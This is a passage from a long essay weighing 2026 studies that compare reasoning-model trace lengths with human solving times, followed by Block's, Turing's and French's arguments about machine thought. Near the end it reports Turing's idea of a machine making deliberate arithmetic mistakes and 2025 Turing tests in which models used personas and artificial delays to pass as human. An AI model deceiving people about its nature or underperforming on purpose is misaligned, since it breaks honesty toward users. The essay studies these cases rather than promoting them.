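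*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a related result for everyday reasoning problems. People tended to be less accurate on problems where R1's trace was longer, and trace length predicted their accuracy better than Gemma 3's output probabilities did.

### Averaging several runs

Psychologists average many people's times because any one person may have been distracted. Arthur did the same with three models in further tests. In the main tests, each model had always picked its most probable next token, which sometimes made it repeat itself for thousands of tokens. In the further tests, the models chose their tokens with some randomness, at the level their makers recommend, and Arthur averaged the trace lengths over 10 or 25 runs. The partial correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. R1's rose by only about 0.04, which was not a reliable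 improvement.

Noise weakens the correlation between two measures even when the underlying quantities are closely related, so de Varda's single runs may have understated the match. But averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B's correlation fell to 0.22 when Arthur turned the randomness up much higher, even with 25 runs averaged.

Human times are noisy too. Arthur split the participants into random halves and compared the average times of each half to estimate how much of the variation in times between problems any model could predict. The trace lengths of GPT-OSS-120B, the best model, accounted for 35% of that predictable variation, leaving about two thirds unexplained.

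### Judgements without a right answer

All these tasks have official answers, and developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, asked whether the match extends to content moderation, where people can reasonably disagree. For each of 15 pairs of invented social media posts, 1,854 American adults chose the post more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs.

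Davidson set the difficulty in advance. If one post in a pair contains a racist slur and the other contains no slur, a person can decide from that alone. If the posts are equally offensive, because both contain the same slur or neither contains one, the person has to consider the topic, the replies or the number of likes. People took 31% longer on the equally offensive pairs. The models' traces were longer on those pairs too, by 51% for Gemini up to 306% for a small Qwen model. These percentages are not directly comparable, because people's times include reading the posts and clicking, and the traces do not.

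For single decisions, the correlation between time and trace length was low. It rose steeply when Davidson averaged over similar pairs:

| Pairs grouped by | Number of groups | Correlation, six models | Highest possible, given the noise in human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not grouped | 27,071 pairs | 0.15–0.19 | not estimated |
| Slurs, topics and identities of the users | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
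| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

Only one person judged each pair, so each response time reflects that person's attention as much as the difficulty of the choice. Averaging the times within each group removes much of this noise, but it raises the correlation only if the groups differ in difficulty. When Davidson assigned pairs at random to groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19.

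The highest correlation, 0.93, is between averages, like de Varda's 0.97, but it is better supported because it uses 28 groups instead of seven, all from one task with posts in the same format. Without the groups in which both posts were equally offensive, the correlations were still between 0.72 and 0.88.

Davidson's explanation resembles the priority heuristic, in that people and models turn to other features only when offensiveness does not decide between two posts. Gemini's summaries of its own reasoning are consistent with this. The topic of the posts appeared in the summaries for 95% of equally offensive pairs and 78% of other pairs, and likes and replies also appeared more often for equally offensive pairs. But a system that weighed every feature at once, and stopped as soon as one post was clearly worse, would also take longer over closely matched posts, so the extra effort is poor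 evidence for either method.

The distribution of people's times, adjusted for how fast each person was, had a single peak. For five of the six models, the distribution of trace lengths had two peaks, with short traces for posts that were far apart in offensiveness and long traces for posts that were close. The two peaks could reflect a fast method and a slow one, but Davidson notes that one process could produce both if the pairs were a mixture of easy and hard.

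### How traces grow with the size of a puzzle

A correlation does not measure how fast effort grows with problem size, which is what distinguishes linear from binary search. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, measured this growth in a logical puzzle. We can picture the puzzle as a row of switches and a lamp. The model is given the rule, for instance that the lamp is on only when two particular switches are both on, and records of several trials. It has to work out which two switches matter.

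One method is to check each pair of switches in turn against the trials. Another is to go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each trial rules out. With 16 switches there are 120 pairs. Suppose that in one trial the lamp and eight of the switches are on. Under the "both on" rule, only the 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs among those eight remain. If instead exactly one of the two switches must be on, 8 × 8 = 64 pairs remain, so elimination is slower.

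The researchers gave 3,000 of these puzzles, with 3 to 16 switches, to reasoning and ordinary models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The number of characters the models wrote grew linearly with the number of switches and the number of trials. The models also wrote more under the "exactly one" rule. Another language model sorted the traces by method, agreeing with human labels 86% of the time on a test set. By its classification, the models mostly tried pairs when there were few switches and moved towards elimination as the number rose. Under the "exactly one" rule, the DeepSeek models shifted less and the Qwen models hardly shifted at all.

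The straight line is evidence about how the model solves the puzzles, as Pylyshyn hoped such profiles would be. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of switches, from 6 pairs for four switches to 120 for sixteen. A model that wrote out a check of every pair would produce about twenty times as much text on the larger puzzle, while a straight line through zero would give four times as much. The shape of the profile is therefore evidence against exhaustive checking on large puzzles, even if we ignore the content of the traces.

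Hu and colleagues tested no people and offer the results as a prediction of how long people would take. A human experiment would be worth running because it could compare the shapes of the two profiles as well as their correlation. If people's times curved upwards with the number of pairs, they would probably be using a different method from the models, even if the correlation was high.

### Where the match breaks down

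Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found almost no match in a task about invented words. In one experiment, Italian speakers saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, seemed closer to it in meaning. In a second, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Each experiment had 50 items and 60 participants. Parts of an invented word can suggest a meaning, as "gl-" suggests something shiny in English, so people's choices are not random.

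The researchers tested two reasoning models, R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, with two prompts each.

| Model and prompt | Real word, two invented options | Invented word, two real options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, plain prompt | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1, asked to answer as an Italian speaker | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| o4-mini, plain prompt | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| o4-mini, asked to answer as an Italian speaker | 0.23 | 0.16 |

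Of these eight correlations between tokens and response times, only the 0.28 was statistically significant, and only just. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. In the second experiment, o4-mini wrote more on items where people's choices were evenly split, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.29. R1 showed no such pattern in either experiment. With 50 items, Chen and colleagues could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.25, so a weak link remains possible, but they would almost certainly have detected one as strong as de Varda's average of 0.57.

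One possible reason is that the models were close to guessing when both options were invented. There is little reason to expect a model that is close to guessing to write more on the items that people find hard. Neither reasoning model agreed with individual participants reliably more often than chance, and their own answers often changed between runs. R1 gave the same answer in all three runs on between 32% and 52% of items, and o4-mini on between 16% and 32%, while three coin tosses all match 25% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may miss the clues people use because they split words into chunks that often cut across the meaningful parts, or because they were trained on mostly English text.

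ARC may be a similar case. People take longest on it and models write the most, which contributes to the high correlation across tasks, but the correlation across individual ARC puzzles is weak. Wang reanalysed de Varda's data and found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models, and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3. The four models with the most usable answers got between 80% and 95% of the puzzles wrong, so most of their traces record failed attempts. Failure seems to affect effort differently in people and models. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, perhaps because some people gave up early. Among the models, wrong answers came with longer traces than right ones, but each model tried each puzzle only once, so this comparison is partly between different models.

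The match is clearest where models and people mostly reach the same answers, as in arithmetic, or at least agree on the easy cases, as in content moderation. We should roughly expect this, since Pylyshyn defined complexity equivalence only for processes that compute the same function. ARC also differs from the other tasks because it is visual, and Hu and Wang excluded it for that reason. Testing models that solve most ARC puzzles would help show whether failure or the visual format weakens the match. Their traces should follow people's times more closely than R1's do if the cause is failure, but only slightly more closely if it is the visual format.

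## What the match in reasoning effort leaves open

In the first half of 2026, *PNAS* published three letters objecting to the study by de Varda and his colleagues, with a reply to each. Dujmović argued that similar behaviour does not show a similar mechanism. Vankov and colleagues argued that models may write more on hard problems only because training taught them to. Y. Hu argued that the text of a trace may not record the computation behind the answer.

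### The same pattern from different machinery

According to Hu and Wang's summary of the exchange, Dujmović used an analogy between a bird and a car. We can fill in the details ourselves. Both take longer to travel 20 kilometres than 10, and both use more energy in a headwind, so their efforts would correlate across many journeys. But nobody could discover from the journey times that the bird flaps its wings and the car turns its wheels.

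De Varda's team replied that the match is a real phenomenon that needs an explanation, and that it holds at the rational level rather than the algorithmic one. The rational level concerns how much effort a problem is worth, whatever steps a system spends the effort on. Wang sets out a standard rule for deciding this. At each point, a system should work out

expected value of stopping one step later − value of stopping now − cost of the step,

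and continue as long as the result is positive.

Suppose a right answer earns 100 points and each step deducts 1. On an easy problem, another step would raise the chance of a right answer from 98% to 98.5%. That adds only half a point on average, so the system should stop. If another step on a hard problem would raise the chance from 60% to 63%, it adds three points on average, so the system should go on. The same rule applies to a person searching their memory and a model running forward passes, and both would take longer on the hard problem.

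In their reply, the team accept Dujmović's point about mechanisms. This concedes little, because they had not claimed that the algorithms were the same. But a claim at the rational level commits them to the view that the model uses its effort rationally. If a model writes more on hard problems without getting more of them right, the length of its traces may match people's times, but it is not using its effort rationally, at least if the aim is to be right. It therefore matters a good deal whether the extra tokens improve accuracy.

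### Does the model need the tokens?

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested this on six of the tasks using GPT-OSS-120B. They varied the model's reasoning setting and, in one condition, removed the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. They also looked at twelve sums with one-digit or two-digit numbers. People took longer on the two-digit sums, but the model generated about the same number of tokens for both.

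Their explanation is that reasoning models learn from examples in which harder problems come with longer worked solutions, and reproduce the pattern. A pupil who knows the answers but has to show the working might do the same, writing more for a long sum than for a short one. We could infer little from the amount of writing about how the pupil got the answer.

Vankov and colleagues also argue that if the match were real, longer traces should have made the model more accurate, but this does not follow for tasks the model already almost always gets right. Wang, for example, left arithmetic out of a later analysis because every reasoning model was close to perfect on it. The condition without a trace provides better evidence. If a model does nearly as well without its trace, most of the tokens in the trace were unnecessary, and their number is a doubtful measure of the effort the problem required.

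De Varda's team replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and varies with several known sources of difficulty in arithmetic. They attributed the long traces for trivial sums such as 2 + 2 to a floor effect, meaning that traces have a minimum length however easy the sum.

Hu and Wang then repeated the comparison with people on six tasks, using GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings. The match hardly changed, with average within-task correlations of 0.570, 0.567 and 0.562 on the transformed scale they used. They argue that a coincidence between two unrelated processes would not persist under this kind of intervention, and that the models must have acquired the match in training.

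However, the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the traces were about as long at the high setting as at the low one. The difference was larger on formal logic and relational reasoning, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. If trace lengths stay almost the same, so will their correlation with people's times. Even doubling the length of every trace would not change the correlation. A habit of verbosity learned in training could also be just as stable as a real response to difficulty.

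The statistics are also inconclusive. Hu and Wang calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, of between 0.41 and 0.43. This means the data were about 2.4 times as likely if the setting had no effect on the match as if it had one. By the usual convention, the ratio must reach 3 to count as moderate evidence.

They also compared easier and harder kinds of arithmetic problem: addition versus subtraction, problems without carrying versus with it, two numbers versus three, and one digit versus two. Testing two models in three settings, with problems in both numerals and words, gave 48 comparisons. In 47 of them, the model wrote more on the harder kind, which also took people longer.

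The 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons made three times, because the settings hardly affected the arithmetic traces. Many of those 16 would come out the same way for any system that writes down its steps, since a problem with a third number takes another step.

The result for carrying is harder to dismiss. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problems were in numerals but not when they were in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's trace lengths followed the same pattern. A general tendency to write more about harder problems would not obviously produce this pattern. But Hu and Wang tested the two formats separately, and an effect can be statistically reliable in one format and not in the other without being much larger in the first.

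Hu and Wang's findings are compatible with the results from the twelve sums that Vankov and colleagues examined. Hu and Wang counted how often the difference went in the same direction as in humans, while Vankov and colleagues expected the model to write many more tokens for two-digit numbers. A model that wrote only slightly more tokens for them would pass the first test and fail the second.

De Varda's team took their results to challenge the view that human-like thinking requires a symbolic system, one that applies rules to explicit symbols. In their letter, Vankov and colleagues also reply that researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models carry out symbolic processes internally. Until researchers know, a match between such a model and people cannot show that human-like thinking does not require symbols.

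### Whether the words matter

Y. Hu objected that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce what comes next without describing the computation that leads to the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that a model's description of its method can be wrong.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several experiments on whether models depend on the content of their written reasoning. At Arizona State University, Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not decline. Researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could work in place of written steps. A team from Northeastern University and Berkeley estimated that between 30% and 60% of the steps in the traces of leading open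 models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions, and found that removing half the steps did little harm.

The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that such findings, especially those from smaller open models, may not hold for the newest systems. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning traces.

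De Varda's team replied to Y. Hu that a trace's length can predict how long people take even if the trace is not faithful. De Varda had already said, in an article from MIT's McGovern Institute, that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. He infers that the real computation probably happens in an abstract form, and compares this to the way people think without language.

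Jessica (2026), in *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, a post on a statistics blog, describes a similar argument for applying words like "reasoning" and "belief" to machines. According to this argument, it is unfair to demand complete faithfulness from a model because people cannot fully report their own reasoning either. De Varda's team can assume less about faithfulness, because they only count the tokens. The experiment with dots even supports their approach, because it suggests that extra forward passes can be useful when the text has no content.

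The finding that models can do without half their steps is more of a problem. If the same share of every trace were unnecessary, say 40%, the correlation with people's times would be unaffected. But if that share is larger on hard problems, some of the correlation may come from the unnecessary steps.

A trace also differs from a reaction time because the model learns to produce it. Training can reward the text a model writes as well as its final answer, a possibility Wang credits to Y. Hu's letter. Trace length may therefore reflect both the demands of the problem and the kind of text training favoured.

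### Learning from someone else's traces

Developers often make a smaller reasoning model by training it to copy the traces of a larger one. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models trained this way on DeepSeek-R1's traces. It compared the length of each model's traces with the time people took on the same six tasks that Hu and Wang used.

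| Models | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.2% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.56 |
| Six smaller models before copying R1 | 85.7% | 0.53 |
| The six models after copying R1 | 90.0% | 0.34 |

The smaller models' correlation with human effort fell from 0.53 to 0.34 when they were trained to copy R1. That fall of 0.19 is a fairer measure of the damage than the gap Hu and colleagues emphasise, between 0.34 and R1's own 0.64, because the smaller models started below R1. They became more accurate over the same training, even as their effort became less like people's. Copying R1 also didn't make them distribute their effort as R1 does. After adjustment for differences between tasks, their trace lengths correlated with R1's at 0.32, against 0.39 before training, though that drop may be due to chance.

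This counts against the simplest version of Vankov's explanation. R1 writes more on harder problems, so models trained to copy its traces are presumably trained on longer solutions for harder problems. If such examples were enough to produce the human pattern, this training should have strengthened the match.

Hu and colleagues conclude that human-like effort comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Their results make that doubtful. V3 lacks R1's training in reasoning, and the smaller models had not yet been trained to imitate R1, but all of them came fairly close to R1's correlation when asked to think step by step. Arthur's comparison of R1 and V3 on short stories was also inconclusive. Much of the match may come from ordinary training on human-written text, in which harder problems tend to have longer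 explanations.

The paper's explanation of what went wrong is not quite right either. It proposes that the models multiply the length of their earlier answers by about 2.44, however hard the problem is. But a constant multiplier cannot weaken a correlation. If a model's traces grow from 100 and 300 tokens on two problems to 244 and 732, they correlate with people's times exactly as well as before. The models must also have lengthened some traces much more than others. One possible cause is that the researchers made every model always pick its most probable next token, which had made some traces in Arthur's tests repetitive.

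### Success and failure on the same problem

Wang asks what people and models do once they struggle. Two systems could both spend longer on hard problems even if one gives up when it gets stuck and the other keeps going. A correlation across problems would not reveal this difference.

Comparing all successful attempts with all failed ones would not reveal it either, because people fail more often on hard problems, which also take longer. Suppose 100 people try an easy puzzle and 100 try a hard one. On the easy puzzle, 90 succeed in 60 seconds each and 10 fail in 50. On the hard one, 20 succeed in 180 seconds each and 80 fail in 150. Success takes 20% longer than failure on each puzzle, but when the two are combined, failure appears to take much longer, averaging 139 seconds compared with 82 for success.

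Wang therefore used a regression that gave each problem its own baseline to test whether successful attempts lasted longer than failed ones on the same problem. The data came from de Varda's team and covered the ARC visual puzzles, the intuitive reasoning stories and the relational reasoning problems. In the table, a positive number means that successful attempts were longer than failed ones, and a negative number means they were shorter. The numbers are differences in natural logarithms, so 0.1 is a difference of roughly 10%.

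| Task | People | Reasoning models | Models minus people, analysed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | +0.24 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On the visual puzzles, people's successes lasted 27% longer than their failures (a slope of +0.24), while the models' successes were about 21% shorter than their failures (−0.23). When Wang analysed people and models together, the difference between the two slopes was −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50), which means the ratio of successful to failed lengths was about half as large for the models as for people.

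Intuitive reasoning showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The difference between people and models was reliable, but the effect for people alone could easily have been due to chance.

When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts at relational reasoning were longer for both. In the joint analysis, the slope for the models changed sign, from +0.31 to −0.50. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so a few problems could explain the change. The joint analysis also assumes that a given problem lengthens people's times and models' traces in the same proportion. If some problems are especially hard for models, they may produce long traces that end in wrong answers, and the analysis will then attribute the extra length to failure.

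The same assumption affects the −0.66 figure. The separate slopes for the visual puzzles differ by only 0.47 or 0.48, so the contrast is probably real but may be smaller than the main figure suggests.

Part of the human slope may reflect time spent drawing the answer rather than thinking. People solve these puzzles by editing a grid, and someone who gives up early does not have to finish it. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter 79. When Wang adjusted for the number of edits, the slope for people fell by about half, from 0.24 to 0.13. A model's trace does not include writing out the answer.

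On the visual puzzles, failed traces also contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length. On relational reasoning, they repeated more phrases. *How AI agents search* similarly reports that when AI systems answered questions by running searches, wrong answers mostly went with longer and more repetitive records, although the effects were generally small and some systems did not show them.

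The main limitation of Wang's study is that each model attempted each problem only once, so the models' slope compares one model's successes with another's failures. Wang's regression adjusts for some models being wordier overall, but not for a model being unusually wordy only on the puzzles it gets wrong. The data on people have a similar gap because they don't show which attempts came from the same person, and the people who persisted may have been better at the puzzles. Neither slope therefore shows when an individual person or model stops.

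Wang uses the rational rule for stopping to explain the contrast. People may give up when they no longer expect to make progress, while models continue as if another step were likely to help. Or both may predict the same progress but weigh it differently, since continuing uses up a person's time and effort.

This is plausible, but it shows how flexible the rational level is. The same rule can explain why people and models both spend longer on hard problems and why they behave differently when they fail. If a theorist can choose the expected gains and costs after seeing the data, the rule will fit almost any result. This is Pylyshyn's degrees of freedom problem again, and it has the same remedy, which is to measure the gains and costs independently of the behavior they are meant to explain.

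### Tests that a wrong theory would fail

Wang proposes an experiment that would measure the gains for models. Researchers would run the same model on the same problem many times and randomly assign each run a limit on the number of tokens. They would then estimate

p(correct | do(B = b), model, problem),

the probability of a right answer when the researchers set the limit, B, to b tokens. The "do" means that the researchers choose the limit instead of observing how much the model happens to write. If accuracy rises with the limit, long traces can be worthwhile even though some end in failure. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the later tokens are contributing little. Psychologists could set people deadlines on the same problems and compare the two curves. A model and a person who both stopped near the point where their own curve levelled off would give the claim about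 rational effort much better support than a correlation does.

Bowers, who criticised Centaur and co-wrote Vankov's letter, has long argued with his colleagues for tests that could expose a model's failings. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2024) challenged the common view that neural networks are the best models of human vision, which rests partly on how well the networks predict people's errors. Vankov's letter cites a related example involving Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks on how similar they are to the brain's machinery for recognising objects. When researchers manipulated the images, they found that the networks' predictions depended largely on the backgrounds rather than the objects.

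These criticisms rest on the principle of severe testing. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) explains that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws. By this standard, checking for a positive correlation between trace length and people's times is a weak test of whether models and people share a method. V3 and the smaller models passed it without R1's training, and most systems that write out their steps probably would too.

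A severe test needs problems on which different methods require different amounts of effort. For example, the school method of subtraction requires borrowing twice for both 402 − 399 and 402 − 157, but counting up from the smaller number takes only three steps for the first and is much harder for the second. If people were far quicker on the first problem but a model's traces were equally long for both, people and the model would probably be using different methods, even if their efforts correlated well across ordinary subtractions. If the model's traces were also much shorter for the first problem, that would be better evidence of a shared method than another high correlation.

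Researchers can also look inside the model, as *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* does for errors in everyday reasoning. In one problem, a stew is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people have to say whether the stew gets warmer or colder. The official answer is colder, because it is not on the stove. Fewer than 1% of people chose that answer, but 79% did when the problem mentioned coffee instead of stew. Language models were sensitive to such changes too. On the study's main set of problems, the accuracy of 142 people across 22 types of question correlated at 0.89 with the preferences of Gemma 4 12B, the model that best fitted the human data.

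The researchers then examined Gemma's attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier words. While the model processed "The painting is North of Ali", they replaced one head's activity with its activity for "The mountain is North of Ali", which changes the content but not the relation. They did the same with "The painting is South of Ali", which changes only the relation. These replacements showed which heads affected the answer mainly through the content and which mainly through the relation.

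The content heads better predicted people's accuracy on problems left out of the fitting. Switching them off also reduced the model's resemblance to people more than switching off the relation heads or heads chosen at random. The researchers conclude that the model resembles people because it matches familiar patterns rather than applying an abstract model of the situation.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened on the parts they thought responsible. But the content heads had only a modest advantage. With six or more heads of each kind, they explained 6 to 11 percentage points more of the variation in people's accuracy than the relation heads did, and at most 5 points more after controlling for problem type and simple word statistics. Switching off the content heads also made the models less accurate, so some of the lost resemblance may reflect general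 damage. The pattern also may not hold for stronger models. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people, and both models resembled people less than Gemma did.

The researchers could not switch off anything in a person, so their conclusion that people match patterns too still depends on the similarity of the errors. In the stew problem, people may instead assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew and was about to put it there, a sensible inference about Ali's intentions. Researchers could test this without looking inside a brain, by adding that Ali is boiling an egg. If people still said that the stew gets warmer, they would probably be responding to the familiar link between stews and stoves. If most of them switched to "colder", they had probably been reasoning about what Ali meant to do.

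## Must a thinker share the human pattern of effort?

Differences in effort on problems such as 402 − 399 could show that a model does not subtract as people do, but they would not settle whether it thinks. A pocket calculator and an alien might both subtract in unfamiliar ways, and most of us would say that only the alien thinks. Philosophers have used imaginary cases to work out what distinguishes the two.

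### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's 1981 philosophy paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation about anything. A huge team of programmers first lists every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep its replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

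People can type only finitely many things in an hour, so the list is finite and the machine is possible in principle. It would reply sensibly to every remark, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Two systems could behave identically in every possible situation, yet only one might be intelligent. A system can therefore be weakly equivalent to a thinker without being a thinker itself.

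It does not follow that a thinker must be strongly equivalent to a person. Block also imagines Martians who behave just like us. We trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films before psychologists discover that their minds work very differently from ours. Perhaps one species draws inferences directly from ordinary sentences using complicated rules, while the other first translates each sentence into logical notation, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules. The two species would presumably find different problems hard. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent. His view excludes at least one way of producing replies, looking them up, but allows thinkers to differ in how they produce them.

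### Replies to Block

The most obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block arbitrarily assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Block answers that he is attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, and that one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

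That answer works for his purpose, but the numbers matter when we judge a real machine. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable parameters, so it can store replies to at most a tiny fraction of the conversations it can handle. It must work out most of its replies somehow, even if it has memorised some of the pieces. Language models are therefore not Block's machine, although that alone does not show that they think.

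Someone might also object that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside. He replies with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and holds his own against both by copying each one's moves against the other. We would stop calling him a chess genius as soon as we found out, so even in the ordinary sense of "intelligent", a good performance may not count as intelligent if it was produced the wrong way.

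Block can credit the lookup machine's wit to its programmers without saying the same of every program, because he distinguishes a machine that has general ways of learning and solving problems from one whose every reply somebody chose in advance. He thinks the lookup machine's basic fault is that its processing lacks a certain "richness", though he admits that he cannot say much about what that is. He adds in a note that the same machine would be just as stupid if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, so the basic fault is not that its wit is borrowed.

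This is the weakest part of Block's case, because without an account of richness we cannot tell how much richness a less extreme system would need. Daniel Dennett suggested a more definite condition, that an intelligent system must reply sensibly while averting an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step in a task multiplies the resources needed. Block points out that this is a condition on the processing, so Dennett has accepted psychologism. He also finds the condition ambiguous. A compact version of the lookup machine might meet it if a system only has to postpone the explosion until the conversation is over, but people might fail to meet it if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

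On Dennett's view, a system's complexity profile could help us decide whether it is intelligent, even if the profile differs from the human one.

A match in timing would prove little about how a system computes. In one version of Block's machine, the stored conversations form a branching tree. If the machine can find the right branch in one step, it does no more work to answer a difficult chess question than to return a greeting. But the programmers could store a delay with each reply, based on how long Aunt Bertha would take. The machine's response times would then resemble a human's, even though every reply took the same amount of work.

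In another of Block's examples, a robot contains a complete description of your psychology and uses it to calculate, state by state, what you would think and say. If each simulated step required about the same amount of calculation, the robot would do more work whenever you would. Block suspects that the robot only simulates thinking. Pylyshyn's account of emulation suggests otherwise, because the human algorithm would run directly on the human architecture that the robot imitates. If Block is right, even strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense would not guarantee thought. However, Block calls this part of his argument incomplete and warns that intuitions about such creatures are easy to manipulate.

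### Hiding the difference

Turing (1950) proposed a test that ignores how a machine produces its replies. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing foresaw the objection that this is unfair to the machine. A person trying to pass as a machine would be given away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail to pass as a person even though it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing considered this a very strong objection, but thought we need not worry about it if a machine could pass anyway, because he meant passing the test to be sufficient for thinking, not necessary.

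To pass Turing's test, a machine that thinks differently from humans has to hide the difference. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Later in the article, Turing suggests that the machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to confuse the interrogator. The pause would reveal no more about the machine's method than the "900 milliseconds" printed by Pylyshyn's imaginary multiplication program, and neither the pause nor the mistake would make the machine better at thinking.

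French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, compares Turing's test to a test for flight. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers decide that a machine certainly flies if they cannot distinguish it from a seagull on their radar screens. Helicopters, jets and bats would all fail, because the philosophers have devised a test for flying like one of their island's seagulls. French thinks Turing similarly devised a test for thinking like a human being.

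French describes how an interrogator could expose the machine. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog", because they associate bread with butter. The day before the test, the interrogator times a group of people on many such pairs. The next day, both candidates do the same task, and the one whose times are closer to the group's average is probably the human.

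If someone objects that these timings have nothing to do with intelligence, the interrogator can instead ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear. French expects most people to dislike the cereal's name, which brings to mind words like "ugh" and "blob", and to find the teddy bear's name rather sweet, because it resembles "snugly" and "cuddly". He argues that a machine could reproduce the whole pattern of such answers only if it had experienced the world as people have. Even a being exactly like us but with eyes on its knees would have different associations with crawling, cycling and long trousers, and a careful interrogator could detect them, although the position of a creature's eyes doesn't determine whether it is intelligent.

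French agrees with Turing that anything that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, though Block's machine gives us reason to doubt this. But French also thinks that all intelligence needs some network of overlapping associations below the level of conscious thought, though not necessarily the human one.

French's claim about experience is harder to defend, because people leave traces of their associations in what they write. In 2001, Peter Turney claimed that a simple program could give human-like answers to French's questions by counting which words occur together on 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, a reply from French's side, reported that the program failed even on simple questions because it could not take account of context or of how the concepts in a question were related. Language models use context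 far better than Turney's program did, but the reasoning models that Chen and colleagues tested on invented words, in a task much like French's, did not reliably agree with people.

### The Turing tests of 2025

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute tests with 284 people. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was human. Some models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had to play an introverted young person who knew about internet culture and used slang.

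| Program | Instructions | Interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Play the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Brief | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Brief | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Brief | 21% |

The researchers did add artificial delays. On average, each program waited for

1 + 0.3 × (characters in its reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the message before it)

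seconds, plus a random amount of "thinking time". The second term imitates typing and the third imitates reading. The thinking time, however, did not depend on how hard the question was. If an interrogator had typed "Add 34957 to 70764", a six-digit answer would have arrived after about 3.3 seconds plus the random part, and so would the answer to a much easier question of the same length, if the reply was equally long.

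An interrogator who compared easy and hard questions might have noticed, but few tried. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The character also helped hide the model. According to its instructions, the model did not know much about the world and should not pretend to, so it could dismiss a hard question without answering it.

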